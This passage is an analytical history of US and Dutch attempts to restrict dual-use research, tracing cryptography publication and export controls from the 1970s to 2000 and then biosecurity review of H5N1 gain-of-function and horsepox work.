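Encryption uses a procedure, called an algorithm, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In the 1970s almost all buyers of encryption were governments. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 1977, recalled that the only other early buyers were drug dealers, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, so the spread of good encryption both hinders and helps it.

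Useful and harmful methods overlap more completely in cryptography than in the nuclear case. A bank and a spy can use the same algorithm and key length. In the invented example of hazard scores, the two bell curves would coincide, so any cutoff would block about 1,000 useful projects for each harmful one. Cryptography also needs no scarce material, such as enriched uranium, that inspectors could count. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), anyone can copy a program perfectly at low cost and send it abroad by telephone line, and people can carry algorithms across borders in their heads.

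### The 1977 letter and the secrecy orders

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed public-key cryptography, which removed this requirement. Each user publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical public-key system. After *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to ask for the technical report.

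In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that publishing such work might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Mitchel Wallerstein, 1982) notes that Inman denied any NSA attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

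Hellman had already asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. Researchers who want to comply with a restriction cannot do so reliably if its scope is secret. Stanford's lawyer concluded that publication was legal, but told Hellman that if he lost in court, he would have to pay any fine and serve any jail sentence himself. At a symposium at Cornell that October, Hellman presented two graduate students' papers while they stood beside him, because the university could more easily defend a professor. The government took no action.

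The Patent Office had a stronger legal power, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it order an applicant to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the office told him that he risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. It gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell. After public protests, the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

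According to the National Academies' *The Current Policy Environment* (2017), only patent secrecy and the Atomic Energy Act allow the US government to classify information that it does not own, control or fund. But a patent secrecy order affects only people who apply for a patent, so researchers can avoid one by publishing without seeking a patent.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

By the time Meyer wrote his letter, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had been keeping the same ideas secret for several years.

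| Idea | Secret discovery at GCHQ | Public discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| A system essentially the same as RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 4 years |
| A way for strangers to agree on a key | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |

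GCHQ did not acknowledge this work until December 1997. Its secrecy hid for more than twenty years who had the ideas first, but kept the ideas themselves from the public for six years at most. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, yet an internal history shows that it "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". Ralph Merkle, one of the students at the Cornell symposium, had also independently developed a version of the idea as a student at Berkeley.

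This rediscovery is better evidence for the rediscovery premise than the dispute over *The Progressive*, because no lawsuit had revealed that there was a secret to find. It contrasts with the wartime graphite measurement, which German physicists got wrong and never corrected. One likely reason for the difference is demand, since Hellman could see that businesses would soon be sending valuable data between computers, which gave him and others a strong reason to look for the same thing. But rediscovered secrets are also the easiest to learn about, and GCHQ and the NSA may hold others that nobody outside has found.

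Reviewing the research in advance might not have prevented the discovery either. The NSA examined grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science, and approved one from Rivest that later supported the work on RSA. According to the internal history, his proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

### Voluntary review before publication

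Inman tried to have a law drafted on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to remove Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might limit individual rights or academic freedom.

A voluntary scheme replaced it. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought security clearance for the task. They recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed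 could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the result.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

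By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and thought two affected national security. In both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone. These figures suggest that review burdened researchers little, but they are weaker evidence of what it protected. An author who expected trouble could choose not to submit a paper for review, and the most important ideas were already in print. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through, especially since journals were considering the papers while it reviewed them.

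Accounts differ on how long the scheme lasted. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as people found more uses for cryptography. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. Both accounts could be right if the procedure still existed but few authors used it.

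Wallerstein gives good reasons not to expect the same success in other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography itself and understood the papers, few of which caused it any difficulty. An agency reviewing biology papers would face far more of them and would find it harder to judge what any one meant for security.

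Funding gave the NSA another way to influence research. When Adleman applied to the NSF for a grant, the NSA offered to pay for the work instead. He protested because he feared his results would end up classified. The NSF funded him in December 1980, on condition that he hold back anything potentially classifiable for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent the NSA its cryptography results when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

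### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Cryptography was part of a wider dispute. By the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was obtaining useful military knowledge from open American universities. A panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, concluded in 1982 that for most university research the benefits of total openness outweighed any short-term military gain to the Soviet Union. The panel thought some work clearly should be classified, and that lighter restrictions might be appropriate for a small "gray area" between the two.

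The panel set conditions for putting research in the gray area. The technology had to be dual-use or directly military, and to be developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application. Publication had to give an adversary a short-term military benefit. The United States and friendly countries had to be the only ones with the information. This last condition addresses the rediscovery premise, because it rules out restricting what an adversary already knows. But the panel could apply it only to known facts. In 1975, a year before Diffie and Hellman published, officials might have thought public-key cryptography met it.

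President Reagan chose a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must use classification. The rule mostly treats research as either classified or open, and leaves out the gray area. But it exempts restrictions in existing statutes, including the export laws that applied to encryption.

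The directive still seems to be in force. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it after the attacks of September 2001, and Ashton Carter did so for the Defense Department in 2010. In 2017 the National Academies described it as still the foundation of US policy on restricting scientific publication, and no president appears to have repealed it since. Later research-security policy has focused more on people. For example, a presidential memorandum of January 2021 requires federally funded researchers to disclose foreign ties.

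### Encryption as a munition

After losing the argument over publication, the NSA could still influence products, including through technical standards. In the 1970s the government was preparing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks would use widely. The NSA tried to persuade IBM, which designed the cipher, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim of NSA tampering "totally false". He later said the aim was encryption strong enough to stop business competitors but not a country making a dedicated effort to break it.

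This was a clever answer to the overlap problem. The NSA could not tell good users from bad ones, so it tried to control who could read their messages. Ordinary users would get adequate protection against thieves, and the NSA could still read what it needed to.

Export controls worked on the same principle. US law had long listed encryption among munitions, alongside tanks and body armour. Until 1983 every export needed an individual licence from the State Department, which had no deadline and could refuse on very general grounds. Dual-use goods went to the Commerce Department, which had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could already buy something equivalent. In 1992 the government agreed to treat mass-market software as dual-use if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. If such a program used public-key cryptography to exchange those keys, the key used for the exchange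 could have at most 512 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

Officials also made exceptions for particular purposes and people. Banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and US-controlled companies abroad could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than 40 bits. Software that only checked identities or detected tampering was exempt. Officials could separate users better with these exemptions than by looking at the algorithm, but the exemptions were hard to apply. Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, also included a little code for keeping data secret, so most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptography, including the part that checked identities. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs with no encryption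 if they had a "socket" where a customer could insert some.

### Breaking 40-bit keys

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a computer can try them one by one. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, did this to a test message encrypted with the exportable version of Netscape's web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching a little more than half the possible values. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with one graphics computer that cost $83,000. The computer tested more than 830,000 keys a second and could have tried them all in about 15 days.

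If that machine had run for three years, finding a key every 7.5 days on average, each key would have cost less than $600. That was too expensive for reading everybody's shopping orders, but a trivial price for stealing a company's bid for a contract. Computers were also getting cheaper. If their price halved every 18 months, an equally capable machine would cost about $1,300 nine years later. Under a fixed limit on key length, encryption therefore protects users against fewer and fewer people, while the intelligence agency gains nothing new.

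Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the MIT student's computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. But specialised equipment soon made that length inadequate too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a DES key in less than three days with a machine that had cost under $250,000. The 56-bit compromise protected users only while governments alone had that much computing power.

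### A book and a disk

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the munitions rule with Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption algorithms in Part Five. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and other software turns it into instructions a computer can run. In March 1994 the State Department told Karn he could export the book freely. A week later he asked about a disk containing the code from Part Five. The department decided the disk was a munition and rejected two appeals.

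Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the code. But he thought the government was restricting it because of what it let foreigners do, not because of any ideas it expressed, so he applied a lenient test. Karn replied that anyone abroad could already get the same algorithms from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to examine it.

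He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently. Karn conceded that scanning or typing in the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk. That is a poor defence of the rule as a whole, because only one person has to scan or type in the code, and everyone else can copy the result. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and put the program online.

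### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

A court in California took the opposite view. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a student at Berkeley, and in 1992 the State Department told him he needed a licence to export it. He sued. In 1996 a district judge, Marilyn Patel, held first that his source code was speech and then that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, according to the later appeal ruling. That December, President Clinton moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. Patel also ruled against the new rules in August 1997 but suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

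On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the lower court's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). According to *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, a report by the press-freedom group RCFP, she compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. She held that officials who license expression must decide within a short, fixed period and allow a quick appeal to a judge, where the censor must prove that suppression is necessary. The encryption rules lacked these safeguards.

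Fletcher and Richey reached different results largely because he considered the government's motive, which had nothing to do with suppressing ideas, while she considered the procedure, which let officials delay or refuse publication without justifying themselves to a court. Her reasoning would have allowed some licensing of code, provided decisions were fast and a judge could review them.

The panel's opinion stood for less than five months before Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it on 30 September 1999 and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court, which eventually dismissed it. Mark and Scher rightly warn lawmakers that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. A withdrawn appeals court opinion binds nobody, and a district judge's ruling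 does not bind other judges.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but needed a licence for most of the programs. He lost in the district court. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider the export rules as the government had recently amended them, without holding that the rules were unconstitutional. *Junger* is therefore binding in only those four states, and only on whether source code is protected speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish source code.

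### The end of the limits

The government relaxed the rules in stages. Licensing authority was transferred on 30 December 1996, according to a letter to Karn from James Lewis, a Commerce Department official. Officials then allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. This revived an idea from 1993, when the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government obtain the keys when it had legal authority. Almost everyone who submitted written comments on the proposed standard for the chip opposed it.

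In 1998 the US government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and let banks, insurers, health companies and online merchants in 42 countries buy stronger ones. In January 2000 it allowed companies to sell retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. People could also publish open source code online if they notified the government. The industry had complained for years about lost foreign sales, and the courts had added to the pressure. Some reporting duties and restrictions on exports to hostile countries remained. Governments later applied similar export rules to intrusion software.

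### FREAK and Logjam

The 512-bit limit on public keys remained in software after the policy ended. In the 1990s programmers had built "export" modes into web browsers and servers so that American products could communicate with weaker foreign versions, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker who could intercept a connection trick some browsers into accepting a 512-bit RSA key, even though both sides supported much stronger ones. By then anyone could break such a key in less than eight hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates, including the one for the NSA's public website, would still offer a 512-bit key.

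In May 2015, researchers disclosed Logjam, an attack that exploited the export version of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. It affected about 8% of the million most popular websites that used encryption. Many servers relied on the same standard 512-bit number, so an attacker who spent about a week preparing for that number could then break each connection in roughly a minute.

Software makers repaired both flaws quickly, and nobody seems to have traced a large theft to either, so the actual losses may have been small. But the flaws exposed users in 2015 to the effects of a rule that the government had abandoned fifteen years earlier. Anyone who estimated the harm from the 1990s restriction only up to 2000 would have missed this, because a deliberately weak design remains wherever people have installed it, even after the rule ends.

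### What the delay was worth

After talking to senior intelligence officials, the National Research Council concluded that they wanted to slow the spread of encryption and learn about new products through licence applications, and never expected to stop it permanently. Officials also had reasons to fear publication. A paper on how to break a cipher may alert a foreign government that its own messages are vulnerable. It may also shorten the useful life of American equipment, some of which, Wallerstein reported in 1982, had been in use since shortly after the Second World War.

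The council thought that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad to a "nontrivial" extent. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, and few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in. Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, that found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But many were separate programs that ordinary users would not bother to install. The council examined brochures for some of the foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program, for example, accepted a one-character key. American products were not necessarily better, since an amateur with common programming tools got into files protected by four of eight popular ones in under two hours.

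The delay probably affected small companies and poorer governments most. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of them practically unbreakable, which export controls could not restrict. A government would want the opposite effect if its most important targets are its most capable rivals, although messages from smaller countries and careless officials can be valuable too.

Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength, but they didn't use it much either, so most of the low use abroad may have come from lack of interest. Inman came to believe this too, recalling that foreigners adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had feared because "there was no demand". However, this rough comparison understates the effect of the controls, which also weakened American products. Netscape offered a 40-bit browser online and a much stronger one in shops, and most Americans took the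 more convenient download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption worldwide. Companies could have made separate versions for the home market, but supporting two products was expensive, and about half of their sales were abroad.

Secrecy about methods of attack may have delayed the spread of knowledge for longer than the export rules did. Some of the changes the NSA suggested to DES in the 1970s strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers that was not widely known at the time. Academic researchers did not publish the technique until about 1990, some fifteen years later. That delay was far longer than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography, perhaps because few people outside government were then trying to break ciphers for a living.

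Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how many useful messages the export controls helped them read, or how valuable those messages were. The harms are easier to document. One multinational company told the council about a break-in at its office in China, where intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site. Inman, who had more reason than most to defend the NSA's policy, later said he would have handled civilian cryptography differently. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, he thought he should have asked how quickly the researchers could get their systems into use.

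## Bird flu research and lists of dangerous pathogens

US officials had weaker legal powers over biology than over nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover viruses, and under NSDD-189 the government had to either classify the fundamental research it paid for or leave it open. Biologists and officials therefore relied mostly on review, in which researchers flagged their own risky projects and a committee assessed each one.

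### The Fink report

In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It named seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon.

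The committee proposed reviewing the seven classes of experiment rather than banning any of them. Researchers would tell their local biosafety committee when a project fell into one of the classes, and the local committee would refer difficult cases to a national one. About 400 local committees, most of them at universities, already reviewed genetic engineering under rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Fink's committee wanted projects reviewed before the experiment began, because scientists often describe their results at meetings long before they submit a paper.

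The committee left publication decisions to scientists and journals. It also opposed any category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, which would have resembled the Corson panel's gray area. Such categories are vague, and the committee thought they would drive scientists away from research on defences against biological attack. It considered that a greater risk than accidentally publishing something dangerous. It also warned that limits adopted only in the United States would hold back American research and provide very little protection, since laboratories around the world had the same skills.

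On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which later approved publication of the 1918 influenza genome. In 2007 the board narrowed the subject to "dual use research of concern" (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

### Two papers on H5N1

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, set out to learn whether it could, and which genetic changes health officials should watch for. Each group produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often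 use as stand-ins for people.

The groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government asked the NSABB to review them. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or the specific mutations. Its members called this "unprecedented" for the life sciences and compared their position to that of nuclear physicists in the 1940s. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their statement. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and passed the request to the authors and editors, who were free to refuse it.

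In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to withhold the data but release the idea that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Health officials needed that warning, but the board could not give it to them without also informing every capable laboratory.

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on trying to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on further experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. The US agencies that funded or conducted such work joined them. The moratorium eventually lasted about a year, much longer than the request to redact the two papers. It was probably easier to keep because a few specialised laboratories had to stop work, whereas redaction required somebody to decide who in the world could read the papers.

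In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" in this case. They preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the work to the public and a review of its safety.

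The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper described such a virus and was "immediately and directly enabling".

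Both sides had read the same manuscript and questioned its author, and both had access to a classified briefing. They still disagreed about what the paper would let a reader do, which is a question of fact. Committees can consider details that a fixed rule leaves out, but this vote suggests that their decisions may depend heavily on who sits on them.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request for redaction had lasted a little over three months.

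### Why redaction failed

According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), NIH's director told the board, on legal advice, that the government had no authority to redact manuscripts. Classification was the only formal alternative, and it would have kept the results from the foreign laboratories that most needed them.

The details were also hard to hide. The WHO group noted that both teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The two laboratories had also reached similar results at nearly the same time, which supports the rediscovery premise. But both were among the best in the field, so their results are weak evidence of what a less skilled attacker could have done.

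The most serious practical problem was the lack of a system for giving the details to people with a legitimate need. HHS had promised one in December. Somebody would have had to choose which laboratories qualified, send them the information securely, and keep it confidential in universities and health agencies across many countries. The WHO participants thought this impossible in the short term.

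US law made it even harder to share the details only with vetted people. Export controls generally exempt research that scientists are free to publish, but details cut from a paper may lose that exemption. Scientists might then need a licence to show them to a foreign colleague, even one working in the United States. A government agency couldn't simply hold the details either, because the Freedom of Information Act requires it to release unclassified records to anyone who requests them, unless a specific exemption applies. There was no legal basis for giving vetted people access to the H5N1 details in the way vetted companies saw reactor data in the 1950s, because the reactor data were already classified and the H5N1 details were not.

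Redaction could also have damaged the system that supplied the viruses. Both groups got their samples through a WHO network that relied on contributions from affected countries. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, governments had agreed that countries sharing such viruses should also share in the benefits. Several of these countries would have had good reason to object if Americans then decided whether their health officials could read the results. The NSABB majority cited this threat to international cooperation as one reason for publishing.

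The board expected more papers that only some people should see, so it urged the government to quickly build a mechanism for sharing them. Four years later, the board was still reporting that this effort had failed. In April 2012 the government removed the board's power to initiate reviews of particular experiments. *Nature*'s editors decided that year not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later told the National Academies that redaction prevents other scientists from checking and building on the work. In 2015 and 2016 the journal sought technical assessments of six papers that raised dual-use concerns, and it rejected none of them because of the risk.

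### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government learned of Fouchier's work largely through the American debate. It had no law on dangerous research papers and thought an export licence was the only instrument it could use. The export rules required a licence for applied research in the life sciences but not for fundamental research. Fouchier regarded the demand for a licence as censorship, and in April 2012 he planned to publish without one. A spokeswoman for the economics ministry said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*.

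Fouchier applied under protest, and the government granted the licence later that month. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015. It reasoned that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier already had his licence and there was nothing left to decide (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015).

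Whether a scientific paper can need an export licence therefore remained unsettled, much as the US encryption cases ended without a Supreme Court ruling. Licensing also works poorly for publication. An official can approve the sale of a machine to a buyer in Canada and refuse one in North Korea, but a journal article reaches both at once, so the official must either allow it for everyone or ban it.

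### Fifteen agents and seven effects

On 29 March 2012, while the NSABB was meeting, the US government announced the first of several policies for identifying such projects earlier.

| Measure | Research covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | Work on 15 listed agents that could have one of seven listed effects | Review by the agencies that funded or conducted the work |
| 2014 policy | The same agents and effects | Review by universities and other institutions as well |
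| Pause, 2014 to 2017 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals | No new or continued federal funding |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Departmental review before funding |

The 2012 policy had three tests. First, a project had to involve one of 15 pathogens and toxins, among them highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola, anthrax and smallpox. Second, officials had to expect it to have one of seven effects, which largely repeated the Fink report's seven classes. If a project met both conditions, they judged whether it fitted the general definition of DURC. The lists were clear-cut, but a project that matched them was only referred to a committee.

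A project that met all three tests could still go ahead. The funding agency and the researchers would agree on a plan to reduce the risk, for example by redesigning the experiment, improving security or changing how and when they announced the results. If that was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw its money. By June 2017 no agency had reported using redaction under the policy.

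The Fink committee had applied its seven classes to microbes in general. The government added a list of agents, which made the rule much easier to apply because anyone can check whether a laboratory works with anthrax. But the danger of a project depends on what its results would let someone do, and the organism's name is only a rough guide to that. Scientists who advised the National Academies in 2017 called the policy both too broad and too narrow.

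### What the list missed

In January 2018 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues published a paper on how they had built the horsepox virus from commercially made DNA. Horsepox does not infect people and seems to have disappeared from nature, but it is closely related to smallpox. Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the paper made it easier to make smallpox the same way.

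Hardly anyone has immunity to smallpox. Only two laboratories, in Atlanta and in Novosibirsk in Russia, officially hold the virus, and their scientists need permission from a WHO committee to study it. No other pathogen has such strict controls on physical samples. If someone can build the virus from DNA ordered from a supplier, those controls protect much less, and keeping the instructions secret matters more.

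NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave three separate reasons at the time why the US policy did not apply to the horsepox work. A private company, Tonix, had paid for it, the laboratory was in Canada, and the policy's list of 15 agents included smallpox but not horsepox, a harmless relative from which someone could learn how to make smallpox. The list would not have covered the 2001 mousepox study that helped start the debate either, because mousepox was not on it.

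Evans got approval from his university's biosafety officers, but they mainly had to consider whether the virus might escape and infect people or animals nearby, and horsepox posed little such danger. Evans thought the authorities might not have fully appreciated the work's significance. He belonged to the WHO committee on smallpox research, but the committee learned of the experiment only after he had finished. Several scientists then wrote to the journal's publisher to oppose publication. The publisher went ahead after an internal review that it did not make public.

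Experts disagreed about how much the paper added. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy said it contained steps he would not have known how to do, while some virologists saw no major technical advance. Inglesby argued that even if the virologists were right, nobody needed to put the full instructions in one place. Collecting them creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

A longer list would not have solved all of these problems. It might have included horsepox, but US funding rules do not apply to a Canadian laboratory paid by a company. Adding pathogens to it would also not have helped with research that involves no laboratory work, such as a 2005 paper that used a computer model to examine a possible attack on the food supply. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, scientists who had served on the NSABB, expected more such research and noted that the people who do it often know little about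 biosafety rules.

### Harmless work on listed agents

The list also covered work that posed little danger. Botulinum toxin is a poison that doctors use in tiny doses to treat muscle disorders. Other US rules exempt small quantities of it, but the DURC policy did not. Wright State University's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)* instructed staff to have work with any amount evaluated.

For most such projects, the policies probably added paperwork and some delay. They rarely stopped a project outright, so their excess breadth was a smaller fault than it looks. The bigger problem may have been that scientists gave less thought to the risks of their own work. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies that few of his colleagues knew about DURC, and that many thought the rules were for other people, whose work was explicitly about dangerous problems. A list encourages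 this belief, because a scientist whose organism isn't on it has no reason to consider the risks further.

Lists have worked better for controlling the pathogens themselves. The US Select Agent Program began in 1996, after a man with ties to white supremacist groups tried to obtain plague bacteria from a culture collection. Laboratories must register before they hold a listed pathogen, and since 2002 their staff have needed background checks. Between 2004 and 2010, the about 10,000 people who worked under the programme reported no thefts, one lost shipment out of 3,412, and 11 infections, none of them fatal. Some experts suspect that the threat of punishment discourages laboratories from reporting near misses. Even so, a list suits this purpose much better, because inspectors can look for a listed pathogen, whereas officials trying to identify dangerous findings have to guess which organism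 they will come from.

### The funding pause

In the summer of 2014 several federal laboratories had serious safety lapses. Concern shifted from terrorists who might copy an experiment to viruses that might escape from a laboratory. This weakened the case for withholding papers, since the only ways to prevent a laboratory accident are to stop the work or do it more safely.

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The pause covered projects that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. It stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

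Some of the 21 halted projects aimed at better vaccines for seasonal flu. After critics complained, NIH let ten continue, leaving eight on influenza and three on MERS without funding, according to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*. This is one of the few cases where a government's later decisions give a rough measure of how far a ban on techniques overreached. Officials may have released some of the ten because the work was urgent rather than safe, so the figure is not an exact error rate. But it shows how much useful work even a narrowly worded ban can stop, at least until someone examines the projects individually.

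The remaining projects waited until 19 December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. HHS then replaced it with a review framework.

### How few projects the 2017 framework examined

The new framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, rather than research on a fixed list of agents. Such a pathogen is roughly a virus or bacterium that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread widely and kill many people. Agencies had to refer proposals for this research to a review group at HHS, which advised on whether and how to fund it.

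Almost no proposals reached that group. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that it had reviewed three by January 2023, all referred by NIH. The department's record, ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, lists two projects that NIH funded in 2019 after changes to reduce the risks, and two more that NIH referred from 2019 on. Both counts average no more than one project a year.

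Dangerous projects may be rare, or researchers may have avoided proposing them. More worryingly, agencies may not have been referring them. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, raised this problem and recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" so that agencies would apply the test consistently. Scientists do experiments because they don't know the result, so a funding agency that reads the phrase strictly can almost always say that it did not expect a more dangerous virus. The 2017 test corrected the failure of the 15-agent list by covering what an experiment was expected to produce rather than which pathogen it began with, but it let the agency that wanted to fund the work decide whether the test applied.

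### Whether the research was worth the risk

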